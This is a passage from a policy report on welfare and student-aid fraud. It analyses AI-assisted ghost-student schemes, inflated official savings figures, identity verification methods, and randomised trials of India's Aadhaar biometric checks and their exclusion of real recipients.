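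AI helps much less with the other steps in making a false claim. Somebody has to receive the money, which takes a bank account, a debit card or a postal address. A generated face doesn't add a birth to the civil register or a number to the Social Security files, so the fraudster still needs a real person's details or a corrupt clerk. If claimants have to appear at an office, someone still has to go in person.

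The worked model treated k as a single number. It helps here to split it into parts:

k = a / p + c

where a is the cost of one attempt, p is the chance that an attempt gets paid, and c is the cost of collecting the money from each success. Suppose an attempt costs $5, one in 20 succeeds and collecting costs $100. The fraudster spends $100 on attempts and $100 on collection for every success, so k is $200, as in the model. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to 5 cents, 20 attempts cost $1 and k falls to $101.

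The agency could try to restore the old k by rejecting more applications, but it would have to let through only about one false claim in 2,000 instead of one in 20. Or it could make collecting the money cost a fraudster $99 more, for example by checking that the bank account belongs to the applicant. Cheap applications therefore do more damage to agencies that rely only on screening forms than to agencies that also control where the money goes.

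This is also why the prices criminals charge for stolen or synthetic identities are a poor guide to k. The price covers one input to one attempt, and excludes the cost of failed attempts and of collecting the payout.

### How a ghost student gets paid

A "ghost student" is a false enrolment that someone uses to collect financial aid. The fraudster enrols at a college, usually with a real person's stolen details, and submits the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The college deducts tuition and fees from the award and refunds the rest to whoever controls the student's account. Community colleges are attractive targets, presumably because low fees leave more to refund.

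Victims of identity fraud may not know it has happened. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) describes a 33-year-old cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin who learned from an investigator that criminals had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name. The first missed payment was about to damage his credit.

Most fraud attempts earn nothing. California's community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in stolen aid, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). That is about $9 per application. The FBI told ABC News in November 2026 that it knew of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million in thefts, or about $157 per account.

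Some smaller rings made far more from each identity:

| Scheme | Identities | Money | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California college applications, 2024 | 1.2m | $11.1m | $9 | Fortune |
| Aid accounts known to the FBI | 830,000 | $130m | $157 | ABC News |
| Wisconsin ring, 2018–21 | Nearly 300, stolen | $404,000 | $1,350 | U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General |
| Michigan ring, over ten years | 1,200, at least some lent | Over $10m | $8,300 | U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General |
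| North Carolina ring, 2016–23 | About 80, lent | $3.6m | $45,000 | U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General |

The averages are rough because applications, accounts and people are different units, and because the North Carolina sum is the amount a court ordered the ringleader to repay. But the differences are too large to come from how the cases were counted. The ringleader recruited "straw students", real people who lent their details for a share of the money. She then impersonated them in their online classes, did their coursework and wrote to their colleges so that the aid kept coming.

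That took years of work for about 80 identities. AI could now do much of the coursework, which may be a bigger threat than faster form-filling because it could let scammers commit this patient kind of fraud on a larger scale. There are signs of this in California, where some scammers now complete a whole semester of courses to look genuine before stealing aid the following term, according to Burke and Willis (2026), in *Inside California community colleges’ persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud*.

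None of this fraud needed AI to start. The Michigan scheme ran for a decade, and the prosecutor quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice called it an "industrial-scale operation". CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) reports that in 2021, before ChatGPT, California officials suspected about 20 percent of community college applicants of being fake. The share rose to around 25 percent in January 2024 and 34 percent in spring 2025.

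AI probably explains part of that later rise, but the checks were also weak. The U.S. Department of Education says that under the previous administration, fewer than 1 percent of students had to verify their identity after submitting the FAFSA. The Department has a political motive for blaming its predecessors, but if the figure is right, p was high just as AI was lowering a, and both push k down. Counts of applications can't show how much of the rise came from AI and how much from weak checks.

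### Money blocked and money stolen

Most of the large fraud figures count failed attempts. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud that year. An official said in a speech that the total had passed $2 billion by July 2026 (Carrasco, *ED Hosts Summit Focused on Combatting Fraud in Student Aid Programs*).

A figure in the same speech suggests how the Department arrives at such totals. It had rejected 53,000 fraudulent applications since April and put the saving at $212 million, or $4,000 each. That may be a fair value for a false claim that succeeds, but few do. If a success is worth $4,000, only about one in 25 of the FBI's 830,000 accounts would have to succeed to produce the average of $157. At that rate, the 53,000 rejections would have saved about $8 million. The true saving could be much higher, because more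 claims would have succeeded without the new check, but it is very unlikely to be $212 million.

Another part of the total is hard to reconcile with the Department's statements. In June, the U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement* said data sharing with the Social Security Administration had saved more than $30 million. In July, the official put the savings at $1 billion. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of fraud.

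California disputes the Department's figure for the state's colleges. The Department said its identity policy had prevented more than $171 million in fraud there, many times what the colleges lost in their worst year. A state official told CalMatters that the policy had no effect, because most colleges were already doing what it required. The head of N2N, a company that sells fraud detection to the colleges, said there was "no basis for those numbers". N2N estimates that it has prevented over $34 million in fraud, but that figure also deserves caution because the company is advertising its product.

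The State of California's *How California Leads the Nation in Preventing Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, a website that attacks President Trump by name, says the state has stopped more than $125 billion in identity-theft-related fraud. That is close to GAO's upper estimate for all successful unemployment fraud nationwide during the pandemic.

Figures for money actually stolen from student aid are much smaller. Harris (2025), in *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud*, reports that investigators found nearly $90 million in fraudulent payments. The FBI's figure is $130 million, and investigators quoted in The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers* (2026) put it at about $200 million. Even if fraudsters stole all $200 million in one year, that would be 0.2 percent of annual federal student aid.

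All of these are minimums because undetected fraud isn't counted. ABC News reports that officials put the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The education secretary has said that billions were stolen, but her statement doesn't show how she reached that figure.

More than $30 million of the $90 million went to people who had died. A check against death records could have stopped those payments, no matter how convincing the forged documents were.

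### Why losses fell in California

California's community colleges provide the best evidence on whether defenders can keep up with scammers. Between January and March 2025, scammers took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid from the colleges. CalMatters reports that in spring 2026 the colleges had lost just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid. Combined losses fell by more than 70 percent in a year when AI tools got better and cheaper.

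New federal screening can't explain much of this, because it began only on 26 April 2026. Universal identity checks can't either, since only about half of the students were verifying their identity by May. The state had improved the filters on its application website. About two-thirds of the colleges were using N2N's AI software to pick out suspicious applicants, and others used a rival product. In the Sacramento district, the share of applications that officials suspected fell from 64 percent in early 2025 to about 12 percent.

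Screening software seems to work best when it compares applications with one another. A dependent student's FAFSA needs a parent's details, and fraudsters reused the same details across applications. The Education Department's inspector general found 12,026 student identities attached to 1,991 parents who were probably unrelated to them. A clerk reading any one of these forms might have seen nothing unusual. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that unusual patterns in aid data also led to the first five defendants in a national investigation.

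To avoid this kind of detection, a gang has to find more parents, bank accounts and addresses, which raises the cost of each attempt again. This helps the defence, because bulk fraud is profitable only if the gang can reuse them. But a match stops fraud only if somebody acts on it. The inspector general warned the Department about 189 overused parent identities in March 2025, and 125 of them later appeared on new forms.

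The colleges also considered an application fee of up to $10. Adler and colleagues doubt that fees deter fraudsters with a profitable scheme, but this scheme depended on a very low cost per attempt. At $10 each, the 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 would have cost $12 million, more than the $11.1 million they brought in. Fraudsters would presumably have sent fewer and better applications, and millions of real applicants would have paid too. The state dropped the idea once losses began to fall.

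Defending against fake students has been expensive. CalMatters (2025) reports that lawmakers allocated roughly $150 million to cybersecurity between 2022 and April 2025, while fake students took just over $10 million of the $1.7 billion in federal aid paid over 12 months. The $150 million also paid for things other than fraud checks, and losses would have been higher without it, but the model's break-even test for a check should still include that spending.

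It also hasn't ended the fraud. Burke and Willis report that scammers still steal hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Some pretend to be homeless or under 18 to avoid verification. Colleges require less proof from homeless and minor students because they often can't produce the usual documents, so closing the loophole would hurt some of the applicants who most need aid.

Some fraudsters may have moved to other states or got better at staying hidden. Either would make California's improvement look larger than it was.

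### The real students behind the flags

Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) explains that the federal system that began in April 2026 sorts every applicant into one of four risk levels. Low-risk applicants notice nothing. Moderate-risk applicants also go through, but their colleges get a warning. High-risk applicants have to show a government-issued ID and take a picture on a phone or tablet's live camera, all in one sitting. The system rejects the highest-risk applicants without offering them the camera check. Anyone it rejects can still prove their identity to a college.

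The Department says it rarely flags real students. *ED's plan to weed out fake student aid applications* (Community College Daily, 2026) reports that under an earlier version of the check, only 0.4 percent of flagged students were legitimate and went on to verify their identity. This figure leaves out any real students who gave up, so the share of flagged students who were real could be higher. Out of 1,000 flagged students, 4 would have verified their identity. If 5 percent of the other 996 were real, about 50 legitimate students would have lost their aid, roughly 12 times as many as the check cleared.

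Checks probably make some real students give up. McKibben and Gavin (2026), in *The Hidden Power Grab in "Fraud Prevention"*, cite a finding that being selected for the older FAFSA checks made students 3.8 percentage points less likely to enroll. More than 70 percent of students who completed those checks saw no change in their grant. The older checks often concerned income rather than identity, so a quick camera check could have a smaller effect, though the effect could be larger for students without a smartphone or current ID. McKibben and Gavin are advocates who oppose the new legislation, but they call stopping identity-theft rings "a good thing".

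Fraud checks can affect even students who pass them. CalMatters' *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later* (2026) reports that updated federal fraud protections delayed aid notifications by several weeks. A student who doesn't know how much aid to expect may not be able to choose a college.

Even with an accurate detector, real people make up a larger share of those flagged when a programme has less fraud. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fake faces and wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones. If 34 percent of a million applicants are fake, as officials suspected in California, it catches 306,000 fakes and flags 13,200 real people, who make up 4 percent of everyone flagged. If only 1 percent are fake, it catches 9,000 fakes and flags 19,800 real people, who make up more than two-thirds of everyone flagged. A payment that almost everybody is entitled to would probably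 be closer to the second case.

The 90 and 2 percent figures are invented. Federal Student Aid's announcement gives no error rate for its camera check, and there appears to be no public independent test of it. A laboratory score for face matching would help, but it wouldn't reflect people who had no suitable phone or who closed the page. McKibben and Gavin want GAO to evaluate the system before Congress makes such checks permanent. The House has already voted 249 to 172 for a bill that would require flagged applicants to appear in person or on live video before they receive aid.

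Live video is a weaker test than a visit. CalMatters reports that a suspected fraudster in San Diego appeared on Zoom with a valid-looking ID that matched the face on screen. Staff became suspicious only because the student's account was logging in from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. The face may have been synthetic, or a real person may have used a forged card. Either way, the college might have approved the student if it had relied on the call alone.

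### What a digital signature proves

An agency can check digitally signed files instead of trying to detect forged images. A state licensing office can put a driver's name, photograph and date of birth into a file and add a digital signature, which is a number calculated from the file using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. If a forger changes one digit of the birth date, the check fails.

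A mobile driving licence uses such a file. To stop thieves from using a copy, the phone can hold its own secret key and use it to answer a new challenge each time. A chip in a passport or identity card can do the same. Even a perfect AI-generated picture of a licence doesn't help a thief, because the agency no longer looks at the picture.

The US government is moving in this direction. Login.gov, a sign-in service that federal agencies share, has added mobile driving licences alongside biometric and device-based defences, according to *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026). *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the national standards institute, Congress and the Treasury are also promoting signed credentials, because AI and large data breaches have exposed the limits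 of checking documents.

Some evidence suggests that chips protect people who have already enrolled. California says that theft from its food and cash benefit cards fell by 83 percent in a year after it introduced cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. This is the state's own figure, and it also credits AI detection and arrests for the fall. The result is a success for authentication, the check at each payment, but provides little evidence about enrolment.

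A valid signature proves that the licensing office issued the file, but not that the information in it is true. If someone obtains a licence with a false birth certificate, the signature is genuine, and every agency that trusts it will accept the false identity. So the fraudster has to deceive the licensing office instead of the payment agency. That is usually harder if the office requires a visit, but one success may now let the fraudster claim several benefits.

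Signatures also don't stop a willing accomplice. Every straw student in North Carolina could have shown a genuine licence and a matching face, because the false claim was about whether they were studying, not who they were.

Accomplices do add to c, because they want to be paid and may talk. One defendant in the national investigation allegedly kept as little as 30 percent of the money from fake enrolments and sent the rest to two brothers in Kenya. According to court records, he tried to recruit his roommate, who reported him. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. Using AI to write a thousand applications is easier to keep secret than recruiting a thousand people.

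Some people have no mobile licence or passport. If an agency lets them upload a photograph of a card instead, fraudsters will use that route too, and k will be no higher than before. If the agency requires an office visit instead, k stays high, but the burden falls on people who are often poorer, older or disabled.

### Which way the cost has moved

Broader figures don't settle whether AI has helped fraudsters more than it has helped the people checking claims. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* that Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, recorded its highest number of fraud-risk cases and the highest share yet for identity fraud. It also recorded many more money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. The rise in mules would make sense if false applications had become easy to make and collecting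 the money were now the difficult part. But the figures count cases rather than losses, and better detection would also raise them.

A senior official in the US Social Security inspector general's office said that both the government and criminals are turning to AI (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). That is surely right, but we can't tell from it which side has gained more.

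The cost of an attempt has clearly fallen, but so has the chance of success where agencies compare applications and check identities. Nothing suggests that AI has made bank accounts or accomplices much cheaper. So k has probably dropped for agencies that still rely on reviewing forms and pictures of documents, but it probably rose for California's community colleges between spring 2025 and spring 2026. This is one state over one year, and the trend could reverse.

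Even if k, the cost to a fraudster of each successful false claim, were high enough to protect student aid, it might still be too low to protect a basic income. Fraudsters keep applying for student aid, so they presumably expect a successful claim to cost them less than the $4,000 or so it brings in. In the model, a basic income of $1,000 a month needs a k of at least $6,000 if officials take six months to remove a false claim.

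On the other hand, a universal payment would remove some of the openings that ghost students use. The Wisconsin man had no reason to apply for student aid, so no second application in his name exposed the fraud. Almost everyone would claim a basic income, so a thief's claim in a living person's name would usually conflict with that person's own. Straw students would have little to sell, since they would already be collecting the payment themselves. Fraudsters would have to use the identities of people who had died, moved abroad or not yet enrolled, or invent new ones. The risk would be highest in the first weeks of open enrolment, when a thief could claim before the real person did.

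## Can biometric ID cut fraud without cutting off real recipients?

The most direct defence against invented people and duplicate enrolments is to link each entry on the list to one person's biometrics. India has done this on a larger scale than any other country. By June 2019 it had issued 1.24 billion Aadhaar numbers, enough for 91 percent of its population. A randomised trial there measured both how much theft fingerprint checks stopped and how much real recipients lost in benefits.

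### From the enrolment camp to the ration shop

Anyone who lives in India can enrol in Aadhaar, citizen or not. An operator records the person's name, date of birth, sex and address, along with ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph. Identity proofing is fairly loose, since people without documents can have somebody vouch for them. Deduplication is much stricter, because the central system compares the new biometrics with those of everybody already enrolled and issues a 12-digit number only if it finds no match. Someone could therefore get a number under a false name, but should not be able to get a second one under another name.

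Authentication is simpler, because the system compares a fingerprint with only the one record stored under the recipient's ID number. It still fails often, partly because manual work wears fingerprints down. In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) report that in a survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of recipients were authenticated on the first attempt, though about 96 percent were within four.

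Between enrolment and authentication, the welfare office has to link the Aadhaar number to its own record of the person, a clerical step known in India as seeding. Someone with a valid number and perfect fingerprints can still go without food because nobody has linked the number to the family's ration card.

In Jharkhand, the ration dealer types the card number into a machine, which lists the household members with linked ID numbers. The dealer selects the person who has come to the shop, and that person puts a finger on the scanner. After three failed scans, the person can ask for a one-time password by text message. About 81 percent of shops had machines that checked fingerprints online. Most of the others had machines that stored the prints and uploaded them later, without checking them on the spot. Under the older paper system, neighbours and friends sometimes collected rations for each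 other. This was against the rules, but it may have helped people too frail to make the trip.

None of this tests whether a household is poor or stops the short-changing of recipients that Muralidharan and colleagues call quantity fraud. The money a fingerprint check can save therefore depends on how much of the loss comes from false identities.

### A randomised test in Jharkhand

The ration system sells grain to poor households at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. An average household in Jharkhand was entitled to goods worth 595 rupees a month, or about $9 at the time, and a dealer could make a large profit by selling that grain elsewhere.

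The state let researchers randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. It began installing them in 87 sub-districts in August 2016 and in the other 45 in April and May 2017. The sample represents 15.1 million people. In a study published in 2025, Muralidharan and colleagues surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries in up to four rounds and compared what beneficiaries had received with government records of what the shops had been sent. Government records alone could not show whether spending fell because dealers stole less or because families received less food.

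The researchers found little identity fraud to stop. In the areas still using paper, about 20 percent of the value sent out never reached beneficiaries, mainly because real households collected nothing rather than because of the few households that didn't exist. Few of these real households seem to have turned down cheap grain by choice, since only 1 percent of those that never collected told the researchers they hadn't tried because they didn't need it.

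The fingerprint check alone did not reduce leakage. Government spending rose by about 2 percent, and the average household received about as much as before. The share of households receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, which Muralidharan and colleagues estimate to be nearly 300,000 people. The usual margin of error for that increase just includes zero.

The harm is much clearer among the 23 percent of households that had no linked Aadhaar number when the trial began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and the value of their rations fell by 49 rupees a month, or 12.6 percent. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Weak phone signals, which many critics had worried about, made no measurable difference.

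Other households lost time. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, and the monthly cost of collecting rations, counting travel and lost working time, rose from 41 to 48 rupees. The state was trying to remove ghost recipients, who were found in at most 3 percent of households, and it probably stopped a similar share of households from getting any food.

### Cutting supplies to match the records

Defenders of the machines could fairly reply that the fingerprint check was only a first step. Until July 2017, the state sent each shop enough grain for every household on its list, regardless of how much the shop had handed out the month before. If a dealer served ten households entitled to 20 kilograms each and two never collected, he received 200 kilograms, handed out 160 and could sell the other 40. With the machines' records, the state could see that 40 kilograms should still be in the shop and send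 only 160 the next month, a process officials called reconciliation.

It did reduce both spending and leakage, but beneficiaries also lost food.

| | Fingerprint check alone | Supply cuts where machines came early | Supply cuts where machines came late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in government spending | Up 2% | Down 17% | Down 9% |
| Part of the cut that was leakage | No cut | 51% | 66% |
| Part of the cut that was lost benefits | No cut | 49% | 34% |
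| Rise in share of households receiving nothing | 2.4 points | 13 points | 4.3 points |

The spending figures for the supply cuts are four-month averages for rice and wheat, while the last row gives the effect in the first month. In areas that got the machines early, monthly spending fell by 86 rupees per ration card, of which about 44 rupees was leakage and 42 rupees was food that beneficiaries would have received. The state therefore denied people about one rupee of benefits for each rupee of leakage it removed, compared with about half a rupee in the other areas.

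Drèze, Khera and Somanchi explain in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* how a rule aimed at dealers could hurt their customers. They imagine a widow called Olasi whose fingerprints the machine can't read. The dealer used to give her rice anyway, because the state would replace it. Under reconciliation, the state deducts any rice he gives her without a scan from his next delivery, so he has a reason to turn her away.

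Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the supply cuts stopped between 1.2 and 1.7 million people from getting rations in July 2017. Including those excluded by the fingerprint check, 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point, or 10 to 13 percent of the population the sample represents. Dealers and beneficiaries complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months, then tried again in August 2018.

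### Was the harm avoidable?

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the exclusion on how the state managed the change. When reconciliation began, officials held each dealer responsible for all the grain that had gone unrecorded since the machine arrived. This averaged 7.7 tonnes per shop in the early areas, roughly a month's supply, and 3.3 tonnes in the late areas. Many dealers had already sold this grain, but the state assumed they still had it and sent them little more, so their customers went short.

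The researchers estimated that if the state had forgiven the missing grain and started every shop's balance from zero, leakage would have fallen by 77 percent without reducing what beneficiaries received. They based this on a comparison of shops with large and small balances, which was possible because the random order of installation also determined how much grain the state could charge to each shop.

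Drèze and colleagues call this "very speculative". In their view, the state had only recovered some of the grain that dealers had stolen earlier, which it could do just once. They add that the reduction in leakage had largely faded within three months. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, reply that it faded because the state gave in to pressure and stopped enforcing the rule. They consider the first month, when about two-thirds of the cut in the early areas was leakage, a better guide to the long run. They also asked dealers how large a bribe a new shop licence would require in future. Dealers in the early areas expected it to be 72 percent lower, which suggests that they thought the illicit income was ending for good. But only about a third of dealers answered that question.

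The clean-slate estimate requires little extrapolation, since 15 percent of shops already had balances below a tenth of a month's entitlement. It is good evidence that the backlog caused much of the damage. But it is an average, and forgiving a dealer's missing grain would not solve Olasi's problem, because her fingerprints would still be unreadable and the dealer would still lose rice by serving her.

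Drèze and colleagues also argue that states can reduce fraud without excluding real recipients. Leakage in Jharkhand's ration system had already fallen by three-quarters before the fingerprint machines arrived, from the 80 to 85 percent estimated in surveys from the 2000s. They credit wider coverage, computerised records, audits and better public knowledge of what each household was owed. A family that knows it should get 25 kilograms is harder to cheat and less likely to accept being sent away with nothing.

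### Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without cards

The same researchers had earlier tested a biometric payment system that did very little harm. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) describes how they randomised the introduction of "Smartcards" across 158 sub-districts of Andhra Pradesh, home to about 19 million people. The state used the cards to pay pensions and public works wages. Each card typically held the owner's fingerprints on a chip, so a machine could check them without contacting a central database.

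In the most common theft from the works scheme, officials reported work that nobody had done, under the names of real or invented workers, and kept the wages. A fingerprint check makes this harder because the named worker has to turn up to be paid.

The state moved a village to the new system once 40 percent of its beneficiaries had enrolled. Local women hired through the banks then handed out the cash. They also paid people without cards, using the older forms of identification, and could pay cardholders whose fingerprints the machine rejected. After two years, only about half of all payments in the sub-districts chosen to go first were going to people with cards.

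Even so, leakage from the works scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, from 30.8 percent of spending, according to the later figures in the 2022 review. Leakage from pensions fell by 2.9 points, from about 6 percent. The government spent no less, so the money went to beneficiaries, who earned 24 percent more per week from the scheme and received their wages sooner. The 2014 paper found no sign that poorer or more vulnerable people had lost out. The share of households that got work on the scheme rose by 7.4 points, apparently because officials could no longer report fake work and had to provide real work instead.

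By allowing manual payments, Andhra Pradesh gave up some of the possible reduction in fraud so that people could keep getting paid. Everyone in a converted village got paid faster, but Muralidharan and colleagues found that leakage fell only among people who had cards.

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the states mainly to politics, since Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service and Jharkhand set out to save money. That is plausible, but nobody randomised which state got which approach, and the states also had different kinds of fraud. Officials in Andhra Pradesh were claiming money in other people's names, which fingerprint checks can prevent. Jharkhand had few ghost recipients, and its dealers could still cheat customers who had passed the fingerprint check. Andhra Pradesh probably did less harm because it allowed manual payments, but it may also have had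 more to gain because of the kind of fraud it faced.

False identities also seem to have mattered in India's cooking gas subsidy. The 2022 review describes a study by the economist Prabhat Barnwal, who examined the period when the government first paid the subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts. Household purchases of subsidised cylinders fell by 11 to 14 percent, then recovered after the government unexpectedly suspended the reform. Black-market fuel prices dropped by 13 to 19 percent after the suspension, presumably because dealers could divert cylinders again. This is strong evidence that fake accounts had been supplying the black market. But Barnwal had no matching survey of households, so some of the fall in purchases could have come from real families who lost the subsidy.

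### What official savings figures count

In a written answer to parliament, *Payment to Beneficiaries Through DBT* (2025), India's Ministry of Finance credited direct benefit transfers (DBT) and related reforms with saving 4.31 trillion rupees, or roughly $50 billion, up to March 2024. Less than four months earlier, the Press Information Bureau's *India's DBT* (2025) had publicised a BlueKraft Digital Foundation estimate of 3.48 trillion rupees, based on data from 2009 to 2024. The ministry did not explain its method, so it is unclear why its figure is 830 billion rupees higher.

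Ration cards account for much of the smaller total. Organiser's *DBT's Impact* (2025), an article in a pro-government weekly, reports that 1.85 trillion rupees of the savings came from the food system, where Aadhaar had helped to remove fake cards. If many of those cards belonged to real people, at least part of the saving is food that families lost.

In Jharkhand, an estimated 88 percent of cancelled cards belonged to real households. According to The Wire, the researchers' sample of 3,901 cards included 213 that had been cancelled, of which only 26 were fake. The researchers counted a card as fake only if they failed to find the household after at least two attempts and two neighbours said it didn't exist. With a sample of 213, chance could move the estimate by four or five percentage points either way, which wouldn't change the conclusion that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real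 households.

Some of the other 187 cards may have belonged to households too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think this was a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. The state cancelled 36 percent of cards with no linked Aadhaar number, compared with 2 percent of linked cards. According to Drèze and colleagues, it did not notify the cardholders.

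An official could report an annual saving of about 1.03 billion rupees by multiplying the roughly 144,000 deleted cards by 595 rupees a month. On the researchers' figures, only about 125 million of that would have gone to ghosts. Real households were entitled to the remaining 905 million, although dealers were probably already keeping some of it.

The 88 percent can't be applied to the whole country, because Jharkhand had rebuilt its list in 2015 and had few ghosts left to delete. Older lists elsewhere may have had many more. Northeast Herald's *Govt weeds out 5.8 cr fake ration cards through digital veification* reports the Food Ministry's claim that India has removed 58 million fake ration cards. Some of those cards were surely fake.

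Indian officials seem to use the word "fake" loosely. According to The Pioneer's *41.41 lakh fake ration cards deleted in 2025*, states deleted 4.1 million "fake" cards that year, although 99.2 percent of beneficiaries had linked an Aadhaar number. If Aadhaar's checks for duplicates work, few of those cards can have belonged to people with second identities. They may have been more like the cards Delhi cancelled. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those nearly 180,000 cards belonged to families with too much income, and most of the rest had gone unused for a year. Less than 5 percent of those removed were people using duplicate cards or cards in a dead person's name. Delhi's cancellations may well have been justified, but a basic income with no means test would have paid most of those families anyway.

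An unused card is also weak evidence that a household doesn't exist. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that the government announced the plan in September 2026 and would give households three months to verify their identity and reactivate their cards. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that a card counts as inactive if nobody has used it for six months. Some of these cards must belong to people who have died, moved or stopped needing cheap grain. But in Jharkhand, nearly all the households that never collected grain had either tried and failed or given up hope of succeeding. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend a field visit and at least 12 months of disuse before any deletion.

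### What the Supreme Court allowed

Critics challenged Aadhaar in India's Supreme Court, which ruled in September 2018 that the government could require it for welfare benefits and income tax. The court made an exception for children's benefits and barred private companies from demanding Aadhaar for services such as bank accounts. It also recognised the risk of exclusion and expected the government to provide a fallback for people who couldn't authenticate. Jharkhand's fallback was a password sent by text message, but Muralidharan and colleagues note that few ration beneficiaries had a working phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar record.

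Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could accept Aadhaar from customers who chose to use it. Its use in welfare has also spread. The 2022 review found 86 uses that were missing from an earlier catalogue of 117, and only five of those 117 had clearly ended. By November 2025, Indians were authenticating with Aadhaar 2.31 billion times a month, according to Kalinga TV's *The Aadhaar Audit*.

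The government may now be moving away from Aadhaar. On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister responsible for village councils, announced, without a new law, that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. The plan is to use voter cards instead. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), an opinion article, warns that a recent revision of the voter rolls removed about 130 million names, many of them Muslims, women and poor people.

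A voter roll records citizenship, which Aadhaar doesn't, and that could be useful for a national dividend. But the roll leaves out children, and anyone officials wrongly remove from it would lose their food as well as their vote.

### Registers in four other countries

In 2020, Togo used its voter roll to run an emergency payment scheme. The roll had been updated shortly before the pandemic, covered most adults, and listed each voter's occupation and home area. Informal workers in the affected areas could therefore claim by phone within minutes, and the government paid them through mobile money. Because the roll predated the scheme, nobody had registered to get the payment. The scheme missed adults who had never registered and people who had moved to the capital but were still registered in their home village.

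Tens of millions of Brazilians applied for emergency aid in 2020 through a phone app, using their tax numbers. The federal audit court later estimated that around 7 million recipients were not entitled to the money. Many of these were real people claiming under their own names, including more than 70,000 members of the armed forces, but criminals also used stolen tax numbers. Some poor applicants could not get the aid until they had corrected errors in their tax registration, and long queues formed at tax offices during the pandemic.

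In 2020 Pakistan, which already had a biometric national ID, paid 12,000 rupees each to about 15 million families. They applied by text message and usually gave a fingerprint to collect the cash. Officials checked applicants against records of foreign travel, vehicles and government jobs. A few months earlier, similar checks had led the government to drop about 820,000 people from its main cash programme because they seemed too well off, rather than because they didn't exist. As in Jharkhand, some older people and manual workers had trouble collecting because machines could not read their fingerprints.

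In Uganda the main problem was the register itself. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by two Ugandan organisations and the New York University human rights centre that criticised Aadhaar, estimated that up to a third of adults had no national ID. Uganda required the ID for its cash grant to the oldest citizens. Some people who were plainly old enough went without the grant because their card showed the wrong date of birth or they had never managed to get a card.

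These schemes differed too much to rank. But in both Brazil and Pakistan, officials who compared records found many real people who didn't meet the eligibility conditions, which a fingerprint check would not have revealed. A universal payment would drop most of those conditions, but it would still miss the Ugandans without an ID card, who would then make up a larger share of the people wrongly refused.

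### Safeguards that have evidence behind them

Manual overrides are the best-supported safeguard for real recipients. Andhra Pradesh let staff pay people whom the machine could not identify, and a large randomised trial found less theft and no loss of access. A later survey of 556 people in the state's Krishna district, also described in the 2022 review, found that 2 percent had been refused rations because of technical failures, usually for a short time. Village officials there could approve a transaction when the technology failed. Krishna is a rich district and the survey had no comparison group, so it adds only a little to the trial's evidence.

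Overrides also make fraud possible, since an official can approve a payment to a friend or to a recipient who doesn't exist. The machine can at least record who approved each override, so that auditors can investigate any official who approves them unusually often.

Waiting until people have enrolled before making the check compulsory should also prevent much of the harm. Jharkhand began compulsory checks when nearly a quarter of households had no linked number, and the losses were concentrated among them. By May 2018, almost every card had one. But the last few percent may be the hardest to reach. In a smaller survey of the state, Drèze and colleagues found that 7 percent of households had no member with an Aadhaar number, and these were mostly elderly couples and widows living alone. Some of the increase in the share of linked cards may also come from deleting cards that nobody had linked.

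Governments can find out whether recipients were paid by phoning them. In the state of Telangana, officials in randomly chosen areas were told that a call centre would phone farmers to ask whether they had received a government payment. Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Weaver found in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021) that this alone reduced the number of farmers who went unpaid by 7.8 percent. The calls are cheap, and they measure missed payments, which government accounts leave out. They can't reach people who have no phone or whom officials have already removed from the list.

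Most exclusion has causes other than identity problems, so better identity checks would not end it. In a large 2019 survey cited in the 2022 review, 1.5 percent of people missed out on rations because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2 percent for other reasons. For the public works scheme, the figures were 1 percent and 31 percent.

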